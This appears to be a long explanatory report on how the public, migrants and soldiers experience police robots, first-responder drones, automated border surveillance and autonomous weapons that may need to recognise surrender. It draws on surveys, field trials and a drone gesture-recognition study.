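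Other police forces give their robots more to do. In Singapore, a robot called Xavier looked for people smoking where it was banned or parking mobility devices badly, warned them and passed the information to human officers. Several Chinese cities have recently put humanoid robots on patrol. Chen and colleagues describe this use as largely symbolic so far.

Chen and colleagues expect little public resistance in China. They cite a 2024 Ipsos poll in which 80% of people there were enthusiastic about AI, compared with 39% in Australia. But someone can like AI in general and still dislike a robot that checks identities in a railway station. Chinese residents who object to a police robot also have fewer safe ways to show it than New Yorkers did.

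In May 2025, Chen and colleagues surveyed police officers in a northern provincial capital, recruiting them through police groups on the messaging app WeChat, and analysed 1,194 responses. The officers watched two simulated 30-second videos. One showed a friendly humanoid robot comforting a lost girl, and the other showed a humanoid robot using facial recognition on a suspicious person in a dark alley. After each video, the officers answered seven questions, which were combined into a score between 7 and 42.

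The crime-fighting robot scored 32.0 on average and the friendly one 31.5, both well above the midpoint of 24.5. The difference between them was statistically significant but too small to matter much. Officers who knew more about AI, or felt that their organisation supported its use, were keener on both robots. Officers under more stress were also keener, contrary to the researchers' prediction, perhaps because they hoped for relief from the workload. The survey was anonymous, but the officers were judging a technology that their government promotes. The survey also didn't measure how the girl or the man in the alley would react.

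### Drones sent to emergency calls

In a "drone as first responder" programme, police send a drone to an emergency call, often before officers arrive. Chula Vista, a Californian city near the Mexican border, started the first one in the United States in 2018. By late 2024, about 1,500 American police and sheriff's departments were flying drones of some kind, according to Axios' *How San Diego police are using AI-powered drones* (2025). Slow police responses are a large part of the appeal. CJTTEC's *Drone as First Responder*, a guide for law enforcement agencies, cites New Orleans, where the average response time rose from 51 minutes in 2019 to 146 minutes.

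Montgomery County, Maryland, runs a typical programme. Human pilots listen to emergency calls live, so they can launch a drone from a rooftop before a dispatcher finishes processing the call. They view the scene through the drone's camera, phone the caller if necessary and decide whether officers need to come. University of South Carolina's *Early research on drones used as first responders reveals potential* describes a randomised trial there by the criminologist Scott Mourtgos, a former police officer. The table lists its results alongside figures for Chula Vista from Government Technology's *Drone Cops* and for Fairfax County, Virginia, from WTOP's *2026 difference maker* (2026).

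| Programme | Drone's response time | Officers' response time | How often the drone arrived first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chula Vista, most urgent calls, 2024 | About 3.5 minutes (average) | Nearly 8 minutes (average) | Not given |
| Montgomery County, December 2025 to April 2026 | 4.6 minutes (median) | 12.3 minutes (median) | Nearly 74% of calls that both attended |
| Fairfax County, first 100 missions | 83 seconds (average) | Not given | 71 of 100 missions |

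The Fairfax figure may start at the drone's launch, while Montgomery County's starts at the emergency call. Either way, the drone is often the only police presence at the scene for several minutes.

Most people do not notice a police drone overhead, Sergeant Anthony Molina of the Chula Vista police told Government Technology. In one video, a man outside a taco restaurant twirls what a caller had reported as a gun, points it at himself, then lights a cigarette with it, unaware that he is being watched. The drone's operator told the officers that it was a novelty lighter, so they knew what he was holding when they approached.

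To find out what people think when they notice a police drone, researchers in Switzerland staged a bank robbery at a police training centre in July 2021, with 52 members of the public as bystanders (Dolata and Schwabe, 2023, *Moving beyond privacy and airspace safety*). The bystanders knew that police would take part in a trial, but not that there would be a robbery or a drone. Following a strict script to imitate an autonomous drone, officers had to fly it to the scene, find the robber from a description and follow them. The drone took off within a minute of the alarm, and the first armed patrol arrived after three minutes.

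In group discussions afterwards, 51 of the 52 supported police use of drones, though many had been confused at the time. One drone had police colours and markings, but height and sunlight made them hard to see, and some people took it for a private toy. Others could tell it was watching somebody and feared it might be them. One wished someone had told the group, "It's not because of you; it's because of them." A person who felt observed admitted behaving differently because of it.

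The drone did not make most participants feel safer. Of 30 remarks about safety, 11 were positive, 13 neutral and 6 negative. Several people pointed out that a drone couldn't help them if a robber pulled a gun. Many accepted police use of drones for robberies and violent crime, but not for parking offences, soft drugs or routine patrols.

This is better evidence than a survey about an imaginary drone, because the participants had just stood under a real one. But the researchers analysed what participants said afterwards rather than what they did, and a paid volunteer at a police training centre has less to fear than a passer-by at a real robbery.

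People may also misunderstand a drone's spoken instructions. *Firefighters' Perceptions on Collaboration and Interaction with Autonomous Drones* (2024) reports a field trial in which a drone told people to go along a fence. Two groups were standing there, and some participants could not tell which group the instruction was for. Bystanders did not see the drone as representing the fire service, so they were reluctant to rely on its orders. They wanted it to tell them what was happening so they could decide for themselves.

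### What residents can find out about a flight

Since 2021 Chula Vista has published a map of every drone flight, with a case number and a short summary. Montgomery County runs a live portal, and Texas requires agencies to report publicly on their drones every two years, according to Police Chief Magazine's *All the Buzz About Drones as First Responders*. A Chula Vista resident who hears a drone at night can later look up why it was there, which nobody in Waziristan or Gaza could do.

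The map still doesn't show people whether the camera was pointing at them, which many want to know. Molina said residents used to phone to ask why a drone had been over their yard, and police would explain that it had been filming a robbery at the mall. The summaries can also mislead. The police used to label some flights "unknown problem", which sounded trivial to residents but could mean a caller had just screamed into the phone.

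Chula Vista residents would need to see the video to know whether a police drone had filmed their garden, and the city has resisted releasing it. The Marshall Project (2023) reports that Art Castañares, a newspaper publisher, asked for a month of footage to check the police department's assurance that it was not spying on residents. The department refused, saying the footage was investigative. In December 2023, a state appeals court ruled that the police could not treat all of it as exempt from disclosure. In San Francisco, by contrast, five police drone feeds were left open to the public in 2026, apparently by accident, and WIRED reporters watched them, according to KQED.

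It is unknown whether flight logs change residents' views. Molina's account suggests that an explanation satisfies some callers, but he was describing phone calls from before the map existed. The Swiss bystanders wanted information while the drone was overhead, and one group suggested sending a message to people's phones. A police force could test both ideas by sending flight explanations to a random half of the households under its usual routes, then surveying all the households.

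### Who lives under the flights

WIRED analysed about 10,000 police drone flights in Chula Vista between July 2021 and September 2023 and found that poorer residents were more exposed to the cameras, according to Axios' *Chula Vista is pioneering police drones* (2024). Some residents told WIRED that they felt constantly watched and were afraid to use their back gardens. Other residents may hardly notice the flights, and interviews cannot show which reaction is more common.

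Police could produce this pattern without choosing to watch the poor. Drones go where people call for help and cross other people's homes on the way, so a household's exposure depends on its neighbours' emergencies and on where police put their launch pads. Chula Vista's drones point their cameras at the horizon by default on the way back, which limits some of the filming. But WIRED could not link roughly 1,000 flights, about one in ten, to a specific call. Some of these may have been for investigations, which the department allows.

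People's experience of the police affects how they judge police aircraft. *Community Perceptions, Concerns for Privacy, and Support for Law Enforcement Use* (2025) draws on a survey of 769 Baltimore residents about planes that filmed the city in 2020 to help investigate murders, shootings, armed robberies and carjackings. Support for the planes was related to both fear of crime and whether people saw the police as legitimate. In a neighbourhood with many shootings and a history of police abuse, someone may want the cameras but also distrust whoever controls them.

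In surveys reviewed by Dolata and Schwabe, Americans in racially diverse neighbourhoods tended to support police drones more, as did conservatives and people who put public safety first. In one survey, about 70% of respondents supported using drones to track fleeing suspects. People were generally more willing to accept drones that respond to a crime than drones that look for crimes. Most of these surveys asked about hypothetical uses, and people in diverse neighbourhoods do not necessarily live under a drone's flight path, so the results do not contradict the finding that some residents avoid their gardens.

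### Less force or more watching?

Police argue that distance protects suspects as well as officers, because an officer who knows what is happening before arriving has more time to choose a response and less reason to panic. Kevin Davis, Fairfax County's police chief, told WTOP that drone video lets officers "dial down the emotions" and makes force less likely when a person in a mental health crisis is not doing what the caller described. The case of the man with the lighter is a good example, though nobody can know what the officers would have done without the drone. A drone could make matters worse if its operator mistook a phone for a gun and seemed to confirm a false report.

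In a critical presentation filed with the City of Berkeley, CLJC calls the evidence that drones reduce force "anecdotal only". That fairly described the examples from Chula Vista and Fairfax. The Montgomery County trial is stronger evidence, but it measured response times, not force. Mourtgos has since studied another large police department and expected to publish results, including findings on force, in summer 2026.

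His first trial does contain one indirect sign that drones could reduce force. Pilots decided that no officer needed to attend in 19.5% of 652 deployments, or about 127 calls, and officers cannot use force on people they never meet. This benefit depends on the pilots being right, so it would help to know how many of those callers had to call again.

The opposite worry is that distance makes force easier to use. The evidence on lethal force is one killing in Dallas and one policy that San Francisco withdrew within a week. These cases show that police will consider using robots to kill, but not that robots have made killing more common. The first-responder drones in Chula Vista and Montgomery County carry cameras, so the immediate concern there is surveillance.

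The critics have better evidence on surveillance. Chula Vista's drones went to about 1,000 calls in 2019 and 4,600 in 2023. Government Technology reported more than 20,000 drone responses since the programme began and 3,038 arrests in which drones assisted, so at least five in six responses did not lead to an arrest. Police can keep the video for up to three years, depending on the incident. During the pandemic they also used drones to broadcast health announcements to homeless encampments, which hardly counts as answering an emergency call. Molina said the department has since limited the kinds of calls it sends drones to because of privacy concerns.

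About 6% of Chula Vista's drone dispatches are for mental health evaluations. Davis sees some of the greatest benefit in these calls, but they are also where a hovering camera could do the most harm, for instance to someone who already believes that the police are following them. Neither his account nor the Montgomery County results include how a person in crisis interpreted the drone. Mental health workers who attend afterwards could ask whether the person noticed it and what they thought it was going to do.

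## How do migrants understand and respond to automated border surveillance?

Border towers and sensors monitor the same ground day and night, whereas police usually send a drone to a place because someone has phoned from there. Most people crossing in secret want to go unnoticed, at least until something goes wrong. When a sensor or software flags movement, an officer in a control room decides what caused it and whether to send a patrol.

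### From sensor to patrol

Near Tucson, Arizona, hundreds of motion sensors lie along suspected migrant routes, together with hidden cameras and tall towers. *Surveillance tech makes U.S.-Mexico border even deadlier*, a 2022 news report by Context, describes one detection there. A group crossing a mountain ridge tripped a sensor, and agents in the control room turned a camera towards the group. It was about eight miles (13 kilometres) away, just beyond the camera's range, and looked slightly blurry on the screen. The agents knew which path the group would probably take and planned to intercept it on the way down.

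Newer towers leave more of the sorting to software. The American company Anduril makes the Sentry Tower, which is essentially a camera on a pole. *A $10 Million Scarecrow* (2021) reports an executive's prediction that the tower's AI would get better at detecting migrants as it learned. He was selling the towers, so his prediction needs checking against measured error rates.

The anthropologist Perle Møhl (2019) describes in *Is it a donkey?* how officers did this sorting in 2017 in Ceuta, a Spanish city on the Moroccan coast behind a double fence six metres high. When something moved the fence, sensors set off a mechanical voice, and the picture from the nearest camera stayed on the screen. Isabel, a senior officer in the Guardia Civil, a national police force, then looked at the picture and could turn the camera with a joystick.

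Donkeys, dogs, deer, horses and large birds often trigger the alarm. Two workmen mending a hole in the fence also triggered it, and Isabel had to put up with the alarm's voice in case somebody tried to cross elsewhere. She tells people from animals by looking at the screen, and it helps that she knows the landscape by heart. She has little time, because anyone who touches the fence is already climbing it. The fixed infrared cameras therefore point into Morocco, where at night they show a person as a white figure on a dark background.

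Some officers claim to see much more than that in a white figure. Isabel's colleague remembered a guard who could tell a North African from a sub-Saharan African by shape, posture, clothing and way of walking. He could have learned from patrols whether he was right about the people they caught, but not about anyone who turned back.

Møhl argues that these sensors do not identify anyone. A body counts as a threat because of where it is, as in the closed areas of Gaza, although in Ceuta the response is to send a patrol. The clearest example is a detector that officers attach to lorries waiting for the ferry to mainland Spain. It filters out engines, weather and animals and displays each human heartbeat as a row of peaks, so a stowaway cannot avoid detection by keeping still.

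### What migrants know about the machines

Migrants who spend months near one border fence can learn where its surveillance is weak. Some of the 358 men who crossed into Ceuta together in February 2017 told Møhl that they had watched the patrols through binoculars, noted which infrared cameras were broken and worked out how bad weather affected the equipment. The men lay under low bushes on a hillside for 24 hours before they ran. Most had failed at least once before and had learned from each failure.

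Most migrants at the Mexican border have less time to study the machines. Newell, Gomez and Guajardo (2017) interviewed 33 migrants and 13 aid workers at a shelter in Nogales, Mexico, in May and December 2014 for *Sensors, Cameras, and the New ‘Normal’ in Clandestine Migration*. Of the migrants, 27 were men and 29 came from Mexico. The United States had deported 29 of the 33, most within the few days before their interviews.

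Almost all the migrants knew of some kind of sensor. They listed cameras, night-vision equipment, ground sensors, helicopters, drones and phone interception. Their list largely matched what a Border Patrol agent told the researchers. Some called drones and helicopters *moscos*, after a buzzing insect. One man said he had stepped on a sensor and agents came immediately.

Their knowledge of how the devices worked was less reliable. People mixed what they had seen with what others had told them, and one man cited films as evidence that agents could locate any gadget. The agent said that people under arrest had asked, "Did you see me on satellite?" Migrants may also have overestimated how much an agent could learn from a sensor. When the researchers visited a surveillance truck, they watched an agent zoom in after a ground-sensor alarm and find a herd of cows.

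Most of the migrants still planned to cross again. They wanted work or to rejoin their families, and a few were fleeing violence. Surveillance mainly changed how they meant to cross. One woman said agents had caught her group because its guide did not know the way and bumped into the sensors, so next time she would need a better guide. But one man had felt watched throughout two days in the desert, and after his arrest he and four companions decided to go home.

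One reason so few gave up is that detection at this border, unlike detection by an armed drone, normally leads to arrest. Several migrants were far more afraid of the criminal groups that control the crossing routes. One said the mafia would kill him, while the Border Patrol would stop him and perhaps beat him. Others saw cameras as normal, or as a reasonable way to keep out drugs.

The researchers could meet people at the shelter whom surveillance had failed to deter, but they could not measure deterrence well there. Their sample left out anyone who had stayed home because of the cameras and anyone who had crossed without being caught. Newell and colleagues call the study exploratory and do not expect its findings to apply everywhere. The study also predates the newer towers with AI software.

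### Why they distrust technology meant to help

Newell and colleagues also told the migrants about a phone tool that activists had designed to guide people to water in the desert. Most said they would not use it. One man thought the activists meant well but feared that the Border Patrol would find him through the phone, and he could not rule out that the tool was a trick. Opinions on body cameras for agents varied more. Some hoped that a recording would prove mistreatment, while others expected agents to switch the camera off first.

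Migrants' fear that their phones will give away their location has some basis. A Border Patrol control room in Tucson plots redirected emergency calls on a digital map. One man believed that agents could find every phone as soon as its battery went in, but the mapping of emergency calls does not show that they can.

In *The Role of ICTs in the Maintenance and Reproduction of Digital Border*, a paper for the human-computer interaction conference CHI, Razaq and Ghoshal (2025) examine phone searches at borders, electronic ankle monitors and restrictions on sending money abroad. They argue that border control now reaches into people's devices and relationships, and that people restrict themselves in response. The paper interprets case studies, so it explains why a migrant might distrust even a helpful app but doesn't show how many do. It also cites research on undocumented workers in the United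 States who were careful offline but less so online, often because they did not understand how the state could watch them there.

### Longer routes and deaths

Migrants can avoid a tower by walking around the area it covers, which in southern Arizona often means crossing mountains or remote desert. In its 1994 plan, written before most of the towers existed, the Border Patrol predicted that enforcement would leave traffic either deterred or "forced over more hostile terrain" (quoted in Type Investigations, *911 on the border*, 2024).

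To find out whether surveillance did the same, Chambers, Boyce and colleagues (2021), in *Mortality, Surveillance and the Tertiary “Funnel Effect” on the U.S.-Mexico Border*, used a method from archaeology and military science to model how much energy it takes to walk across each part of one busy corridor. They compared the results with changes in border infrastructure and with the places where people had found human remains. The positions of surveillance equipment, the migrants' routes and the remains were significantly correlated. Chambers told the news site Context that avoiding detection often takes more water than a person can carry.

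This is good evidence that towers change migrants' routes, and the mechanism is plausible. It is weaker evidence that towers increase the total number of deaths, because the same number of people could be dying in different places. Remains can also lie in the desert for years before anyone finds them, which makes it harder to compare deaths before and after a tower went up. Agencies also presumably build towers where many people already cross.

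Other causes of migrant deaths changed in the same years. *Border Walls and Death on the US–Mexico Border* (2024) found a substantial increase in deaths in southern Arizona after a 2006 law that paid for new walls. In *The corral apparatus*, Boyce and Chambers (2021) found that deaths were related to the combined layout of walls, checkpoints and towers in two corridors, but they did not separate out the effect of the towers. Title 42, a pandemic health measure the United States used to expel people, also gave those who could not apply for asylum at an official crossing a reason to keep trying elsewhere.

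Heat causes many of the deaths, but Arizona was hot before the towers were built, so heat alone poorly explains why the locations of deaths have changed. Heat and distance probably act together, since a detour that a walker could survive in March may be fatal in July. Cold can also kill. In 2021 a guide led a 23-year-old woman through snow in the Huachuca Mountains and abandoned her when she could no longer walk (Buffalino, Hernandez Escobar and colleagues, 2025, *Clandestine Migration and Migrant Risk in Arizona*). Searchers found her remains nine months later.

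Border officials blame deaths like hers on smugglers. Smugglers do choose routes and abandon people, but surveillance may cause part of the harm they do, so researchers cannot treat smuggling as a separate cause. The migrants in Nogales wanted an experienced guide because of the sensors, and an aid worker there said that surveillance was driving people towards guides with links to organised crime.

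Long-term figures are consistent with the idea that crossing has become more dangerous, but they do not isolate the effect of towers. The ACLU of Arizona published a comparison based on the records of Humane Borders, a charity that puts water in the desert. At least 75 migrants died in Arizona in 2000, when agents recorded about 1.6 million encounters along the whole Mexican border. In 2025, at least 108 died and there were about 443,600 encounters, which is roughly five times as many deaths per encounter. However, because the comparison divides deaths in one state by encounters along the entire border, a shift of routes into Arizona would raise the ratio even if no route had become more dangerous.

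### Does detection save lives?

The Border Patrol responds to critics by saying that surveillance helps agents find people in trouble. John Mennell, a spokesman in Arizona, told Context that agents respond to more than a dozen calls for help a day. Along the whole border, the agency recorded about 13,000 rescues and 600 deaths in fiscal year 2021, according to HSToday's *GAO Provides an Update on Border Patrol's Missing Migrant Program*.

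Some of those people would certainly have died without help. But the total does not show how many of them were in danger, or how many of them agents found because of a tower or sensor. The death count is also too low. The Border Patrol recorded 1,141 deaths in its two Arizona sectors between January 2014 and August 2024. Over almost the same period, Buffalino and colleagues found 1,760 in records from the Pima County medical examiner, who covers only part of that area.

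Type Investigations obtained records of about 3,000 emergency calls that reached the Border Patrol's Tucson control room between October 2021 and September 2022. Agents initially ranked more than 80% as "routine enforcement", meaning they did not expect the caller to need lifesaving help within 24 hours. They classed 38 calls as medical emergencies, and only six appear to have led to a search-and-rescue expedition. They never found 299 of the callers, about one in ten, although they had fairly precise coordinates for at least a third of those.

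Mario Agundez, who designed the agency's rescue programme, says the low number of emergencies is a success because agents reach exhausted people before they collapse. A volunteer with No More Deaths, an Arizona aid group, objected that people who have come so far give up only when they fear for their lives. Each could be right about some callers. Agundez admits that the agents who assign the rankings have no training as medical dispatchers, so the rankings are doubtful evidence for either view.

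Agents failed to find the 299 missing callers in one of the most closely watched parts of the border, even after the callers had asked for help. Some may have survived by walking out or meeting a relative or smuggler. Detection can also start a chase, and the Border Patrol recorded 28 deaths in 2022 as directly caused by pursuit, often through car crashes or agents' use of force.

To show that towers save lives, the agency would need to count the rescues that began when a camera or sensor detected someone who had not called for help. In April 2025 GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that the Border Patrol had not worked out how to evaluate its rescue programme.

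### Can someone tell a tower that they need help?

Type Investigations reports that two Guatemalan cousins, aged 18 and 20, hid from drones during the first part of their journey through the Arizona desert. On the ninth day the younger, J.G., was vomiting and could not keep up, and their smuggler left them both behind. From then on they tried to flag down every drone they heard, and at night they lit a fire.

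No help came in response to the migrants' signal. Nobody knows whether an operator saw them, and an operator who did might have had trouble understanding the signal, because an infrared camera can show two figures moving their arms but not that one of them has had no water for two days.

A lost migrant doesn't need a special signal to draw a patrol, because agents may send one to anyone they detect, in distress or not. But the migrant has no way to show that the need is urgent. The agents who watched the group on the ridge near Tucson chose to wait for it to come down. That makes sense if everyone is healthy, but someone with heatstroke might not survive the descent.

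An asylum claim is even harder to express from a distance. Soldiers can raise their hands to surrender, but no gesture means "I am asking for protection", and a claim normally requires a conversation with an official. Someone who wants asylum may be glad to be detected because that is the quickest way to meet an official. But meeting a patrol does not guarantee a hearing. On the day Møhl watched Isabel's screens, guards had stopped a group at Ceuta's second fence and returned them to Morocco. Cameras that point into Morocco help guards act earlier, which leaves people less chance to ask for asylum. Most people staying at Ceuta's migrant centre in 2017 were not requesting asylum, but nobody could have used an infrared image to identify those who were.

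The towers also monitor people who live near the border. The reservation of the Tohono O'odham, a Native American people, spans the border, and Architectural League's *Deserted border lands* points out that residents can be among the "items of interest" the towers are meant to find. A resident out after dark has no way to tell the operator that she lives nearby. Some of the nation's leaders reluctantly welcomed the towers because armed smugglers had been crossing their land.

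### Beacons and phone calls

The Border Patrol provides rescue beacons that people can use to ask for help. Each is a solar-powered mast about 10 metres tall with a flashing blue light and a red button. When someone presses the button, agents look at the person through a camera and decide how to respond. The agency also puts up placards that tell people to phone 911, the American emergency number, and let agents locate the caller.

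| How agents learn of the person | What the person has to do | What agents learn | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower, ground sensor or drone | Nothing | That someone is there | A patrol, at a time agents choose |
| Rescue beacon | Reach it and press the button | The exact place, and that someone wants help | Agents check the camera and decide; the sign says to wait up to an hour |
| 911 call beside a placard | Have a working phone and a signal | The exact place and a spoken account | Agents go to the placard |
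| 911 call from elsewhere | Have a working phone and a signal | A spoken account, often with a vague location | Agents rank the call and may send a patrol |

According to the Strauss Center, a research institute at the University of Texas, the Mexican border had 174 rescue beacons in August 2023, and the Border Patrol linked 214 rescues to them in fiscal year 2022. It linked only 22 rescues to its 2,279 placards, but it was still building a system to track them. Activation counts are no use for judging beacons because they include tests and faults. In one Texas sector, the agency recorded 482 activations but only six people rescued in fiscal year 2015. Congress requires the agency to report how often people in distress use each beacon, and GAO's *U.S. Customs and Border Protection* (2026) concluded that those reports were still incomplete.

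A beacon can help migrants only if they understand what it is for. In *An Elusive Viewshed*, a study of beacons in Arizona, Plath explains that the Border Patrol chose blue lights to avoid disturbing an endangered antelope. Plath found no evidence that anyone had considered what the colour would mean to migrants. In one emergency call, a man mentioned a blue light that kept going out. The agent told him to walk to it and press the button, but he said it was too far away. Searchers have found human remains within a mile of beacons. Plath suspects that some migrants take the light for a sign of the Border Patrol and walk away from it, though nobody has tested this.

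Rescue beacons and redirected emergency calls both bring Border Patrol agents, and a rescue usually ends in arrest and deportation. The Strauss Center found that migrants therefore put off asking for help until it may be too late, when the phone is dead or the beacon is out of reach. Much of the desert west of Tucson has no phone signal, according to the Arizona Daily Star's *Death in the desert*.

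The cousins waited until their phone battery was at 3% before they called 911. An agent promised help in half an hour. Ten minutes later a Border Patrol vehicle drove past without stopping, even when they ran after it, waved and hit it with a stone. Agents had not ranked the call as urgent. They checked the area twice over the next 18 hours and concluded that the cousins had moved on. Two days after the call, J.G.'s aunt used a paper map and the help of a Tohono O'odham family to find him, apparently close to the location he had first sent. Doctors treated him for a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, probably caused by severe dehydration. The United States then sent both cousins to Mexico.

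In *Bodily Inertia and the Weaponization of the Sonoran Desert*, Boyce, Chambers and Launius (2019) recommend a separate rescue agency with a firewall between it and law enforcement. Migrants might then call for help sooner, while they still had water and a working phone. But the Border Patrol has the aircraft, the maps and more than 4,000 agents in the area, and a new service without access to them could be slower to arrive. Migrants would also have to trust the firewall, and most of those in Nogales would not trust even an activists' app that directed them to water.

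## Can an autonomous machine recognise surrender or compliance?

When a border sensor raises an alarm, an officer checks the picture before sending a patrol, but an autonomous weapon attacks without anyone checking first. Its software would therefore have to recognise a white flag or raised hands by itself. Very little public evidence shows that software can do this reliably from a drone in a war.

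### Is surrender a gesture or an intention?

Sparrow (2015), a philosopher, argues in *Twenty Seconds to Comply* that detecting raised hands is not enough to recognise surrender, because surrender expresses an intention. A surrendering soldier intends to stop fighting and submit to the enemy. He also wants the enemy to notice, and tries to make his signal so plain that missing it would be negligent. The signal depends on the setting. A tank crew usually turn the turret backwards, open the hatches and climb out, while a submarine may surface and fly a white flag. Sparrow expected machines to struggle with such signals for perhaps several decades.

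Feigned surrender adds to the difficulty. If a machine spared everyone who raised their hands, fighters could raise theirs until it left and then pick up their rifles. To prevent this, the machine would have to tell whether a person really meant to surrender, which is much harder than recognising the gesture.

Wood (2025), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, replies that a machine does not need to know what a soldier is thinking. The law protects soldiers who clearly express an intention to surrender, so soldiers must make that intention clear, and software can recognise the usual signals. Heller (2023) also disputes that a machine needs human understanding to obey the law of war.

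Wood's reply is convincing where both sides know the same signals. Sparrow's own analysis supports it, since a soldier who makes his signal impossible to miss leaves little need to infer his intentions. But Wood has only thin evidence that machines can already recognise these signals, namely South Korean defence systems that, according to a footnote, "are claimed" to recognise several signs of surrender. These systems can also order a person to surrender and observe the response, which a drone diving at someone cannot do.

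Another reply is that machines can hold their fire. Trabucco and Heller, in *Beyond the Ban*, summarise the roboticist Ron Arkin's argument that a machine has no instinct for self-preservation, so it can keep gathering information about a target even if that gets it destroyed, while a frightened soldier is likely to shoot first. They also report that human misidentification caused nearly half of the civilian casualties in the war in Afghanistan.

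Restraint works only if the machine can wait and its software flags uncertainty. A ground robot can stop and look again, but an FPV drone in the last seconds of its flight can at most turn away. If the software mistakes a surrendering man for a gunman and gives that label a high confidence score, nothing will trigger restraint. Restraint is also risky because enemy soldiers will learn to raise their hands whenever a drone appears, and some of them may kill someone later.

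The risk of attacking someone who has surrendered also depends on how recently a person looked at the target. Sparrow says a weapon is on a "tight leash" if it strikes soon after launch at targets somebody is already watching. The person who launches it can therefore check for surrender. If a ship surrenders while a torpedo is on its way, Sparrow considers the result a tragedy but not a war crime. An FPV drone that steers itself only over the last stretch is on a fairly tight leash, because the pilot chose the target seconds before impact.

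A drone that spends hours searching a wide area for targets is on a "long leash". When it attacks someone, nobody has checked whether that person has surrendered. The more people its target description covers, the greater the chance that one of them has surrendered. Sparrow could not decide whether using such a weapon would be ethical if it could not reliably recognise surrender.

### From a camera image to a judgement

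To recognise surrender, software has to get through several steps, and a failure at any of them can be fatal.

| Step | What the software does | What can break it |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a person | Finds a human shape or a source of body heat | Distance, smoke, darkness, trees, hot ground |
| Estimate the pose | Locates the shoulders, elbows and wrists | A steep camera angle, loose clothing, a missing arm, a child held against the chest |
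| Classify the gesture | Matches the pose to one in its training data | Unfamiliar gestures, such as hands held as if in prayer |
| Follow it over time | Tracks the same person from frame to frame | Lost video, people crossing paths, someone lowering their hands to climb over rubble |
| Judge whether it is meant | Compares the gesture with everything else the person does | A hidden weapon, a feigned surrender, a wounded person who cannot move |

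If each of five steps worked 95% of the time and the failures were independent, the whole chain would work only 77% of the time.

Distance is a problem for the first three steps. Suppose a drone's camera has an 80-degree field of view and produces an image 1,280 pixels wide. At 100 metres, a standing adult is about 13 pixels tall and a hand covers one or two pixels. At 20 metres, the adult is about 65 pixels tall and much easier to interpret, but a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers those last 20 metres in 0.7 seconds. A zoom lens gives a better picture from further away but narrows the view.

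Arms raised straight up are barely visible to a camera directly overhead because they point at the lens. Ukraine instructs soldiers surrendering to a drone to raise their hands to the sides as well as up, which gives a camera above them a larger shape to detect.

In *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem*, Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues (2023) propose training software on drone footage from the internet to recognise wounded and surrendering people by their posture. They acknowledge that the software would also have to distinguish these people from soldiers lying in ambush, who can look much the same from above. Because armies choose which footage to publish, the training data would include few of the confused attempts to surrender that the software most needs to recognise.

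### What one system lost in flight

Researchers often test gesture recognition on recorded images and then show that the drone can fly, without measuring how accurately it recognises gestures in flight. *A Deployment Study of Identity-Gated Drone Gesture Control* (Salih, Chaabeni and Aït Oufroukh, September 2026) reports accuracy both on recorded images and in flight. The small indoor drone in the study responded to seven hand gestures, but only after facial recognition software had confirmed that its authorised operator was present.

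| Component | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gesture classifier | Images from a recording session that it had also trained on | 99.7% correct |
| Gesture classifier | Images from sessions that it had not trained on | 91.0% correct |
| Gesture classifier | Video from the drone, on the ground | 78.3% correct |
| Gesture classifier | Video from the drone, in flight | 85.0% correct |
| Face check | Still images | Wrongly rejected the operator 0.32% of the time |
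| Face check | In flight, with the same threshold | Wrongly rejected the operator 7.3% of the time |
| Face check | In flight, with the stricter threshold in actual use | Wrongly rejected the operator 19.3% of the time |

Flying impaired the face check far more than the gesture classifier. With the threshold unchanged, the face check rejected the operator 23 times as often in flight as on still images. Video compression, motion blur and changing light may have contributed, but the study could not separate their effects.

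The gesture classifier did better in the air than on the ground. Its accuracy fell mainly because the tests became stricter. In the easiest test, the software had trained on images taken moments before the test images and nearly identical to them. Salih and colleagues cite a study by Varga that found the same flaw in tests of gesture recognition for drone rescues. Anyone who reads that a drone recognises gestures with 99% accuracy should therefore ask whether the test used new people and new places.

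The 85% figure is an average across gestures, and the software recognised one of them, a closed fist meaning "back", in only 34% of frames. It often mistook the fist for "left" or "right" because it misjudged how far the thumb or little finger was extended. Raised arms are much larger than fingers, so surrender may be easier to recognise than these commands. But the drone had one cooperative operator, who had practised the gestures and stood less than a metre away, so the results are weak evidence of how well the software would recognise a frightened stranger's gestures from 100 metres away.

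Combining several frames reduced false rejections but caused some false acceptances. In flight, the face check rejected the operator in 19.3% of frames when it required several poor matches in a row, whereas it would have rejected 35.1% if it had judged each frame separately. However, it also accepted 5.6% of frames showing an impostor, up from none. Similarly, software that remembers a raised hand for a few seconds would protect someone who stumbles, but it would also protect someone who has just picked up a rifle.

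The radio link also got worse in the air. In one university room, the video ran at 21.8 frames a second on the ground but 8.4 in flight, and an emergency stop command failed. Any system that depends on a person to call off an attack at the last moment could fail in the same way.

### Two errors with different costs

An example with invented numbers shows how accuracy figures can mislead. Suppose 100 people out of 10,000 are surrendering. A recogniser correctly identifies 95% of them and wrongly flags 2% of the other 9,900 as surrendering. In the second row of the table, flight conditions cut the share correctly identified to 70%. In the third, engineers respond by setting the recogniser to flag people on weaker evidence.

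| Recogniser | Surrendering people it misses | Others it wrongly flags | Total flagged | Share of those flagged who are surrendering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 95%, wrongly flags 2% | 5 | 198 | 293 | 32% |
| Catches 70%, wrongly flags 2% | 30 | 198 | 268 | 26% |
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 10% | 10 | 990 | 1,080 | 8% |

Even the best recogniser in the table is wrong about two-thirds of the people it flags, because so few people surrender. It can still be useful, because missing a surrender may kill someone the law protects, whereas wrongly flagging a fighter lets them get away for now. Wrongly flagging a civilian does no harm, since the machine should not have attacked them anyway.

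For the same reason, not all of the 9,707 people the best recogniser does not flag are lawful targets. A weapon would need to check for surrender and also have evidence that the person is a fighter.

How cautious the machine should be depends on how much worse it is to kill a surrendering person than to spare a fighter. If the people who set the threshold consider it 19 times as bad, the machine should hold fire whenever the chance that someone is surrendering is above 1 in 20, or 5%. Among the people the best recogniser flags, the average chance is well above 5%, even though most of them are not surrendering.

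Salih and colleagues used similar reasoning when they made their face check strict. A false acceptance would give a stranger control of the drone, while a false rejection only meant repeating a gesture. If a weapon fails to recognise someone's surrender, that person may not get the chance to repeat it.

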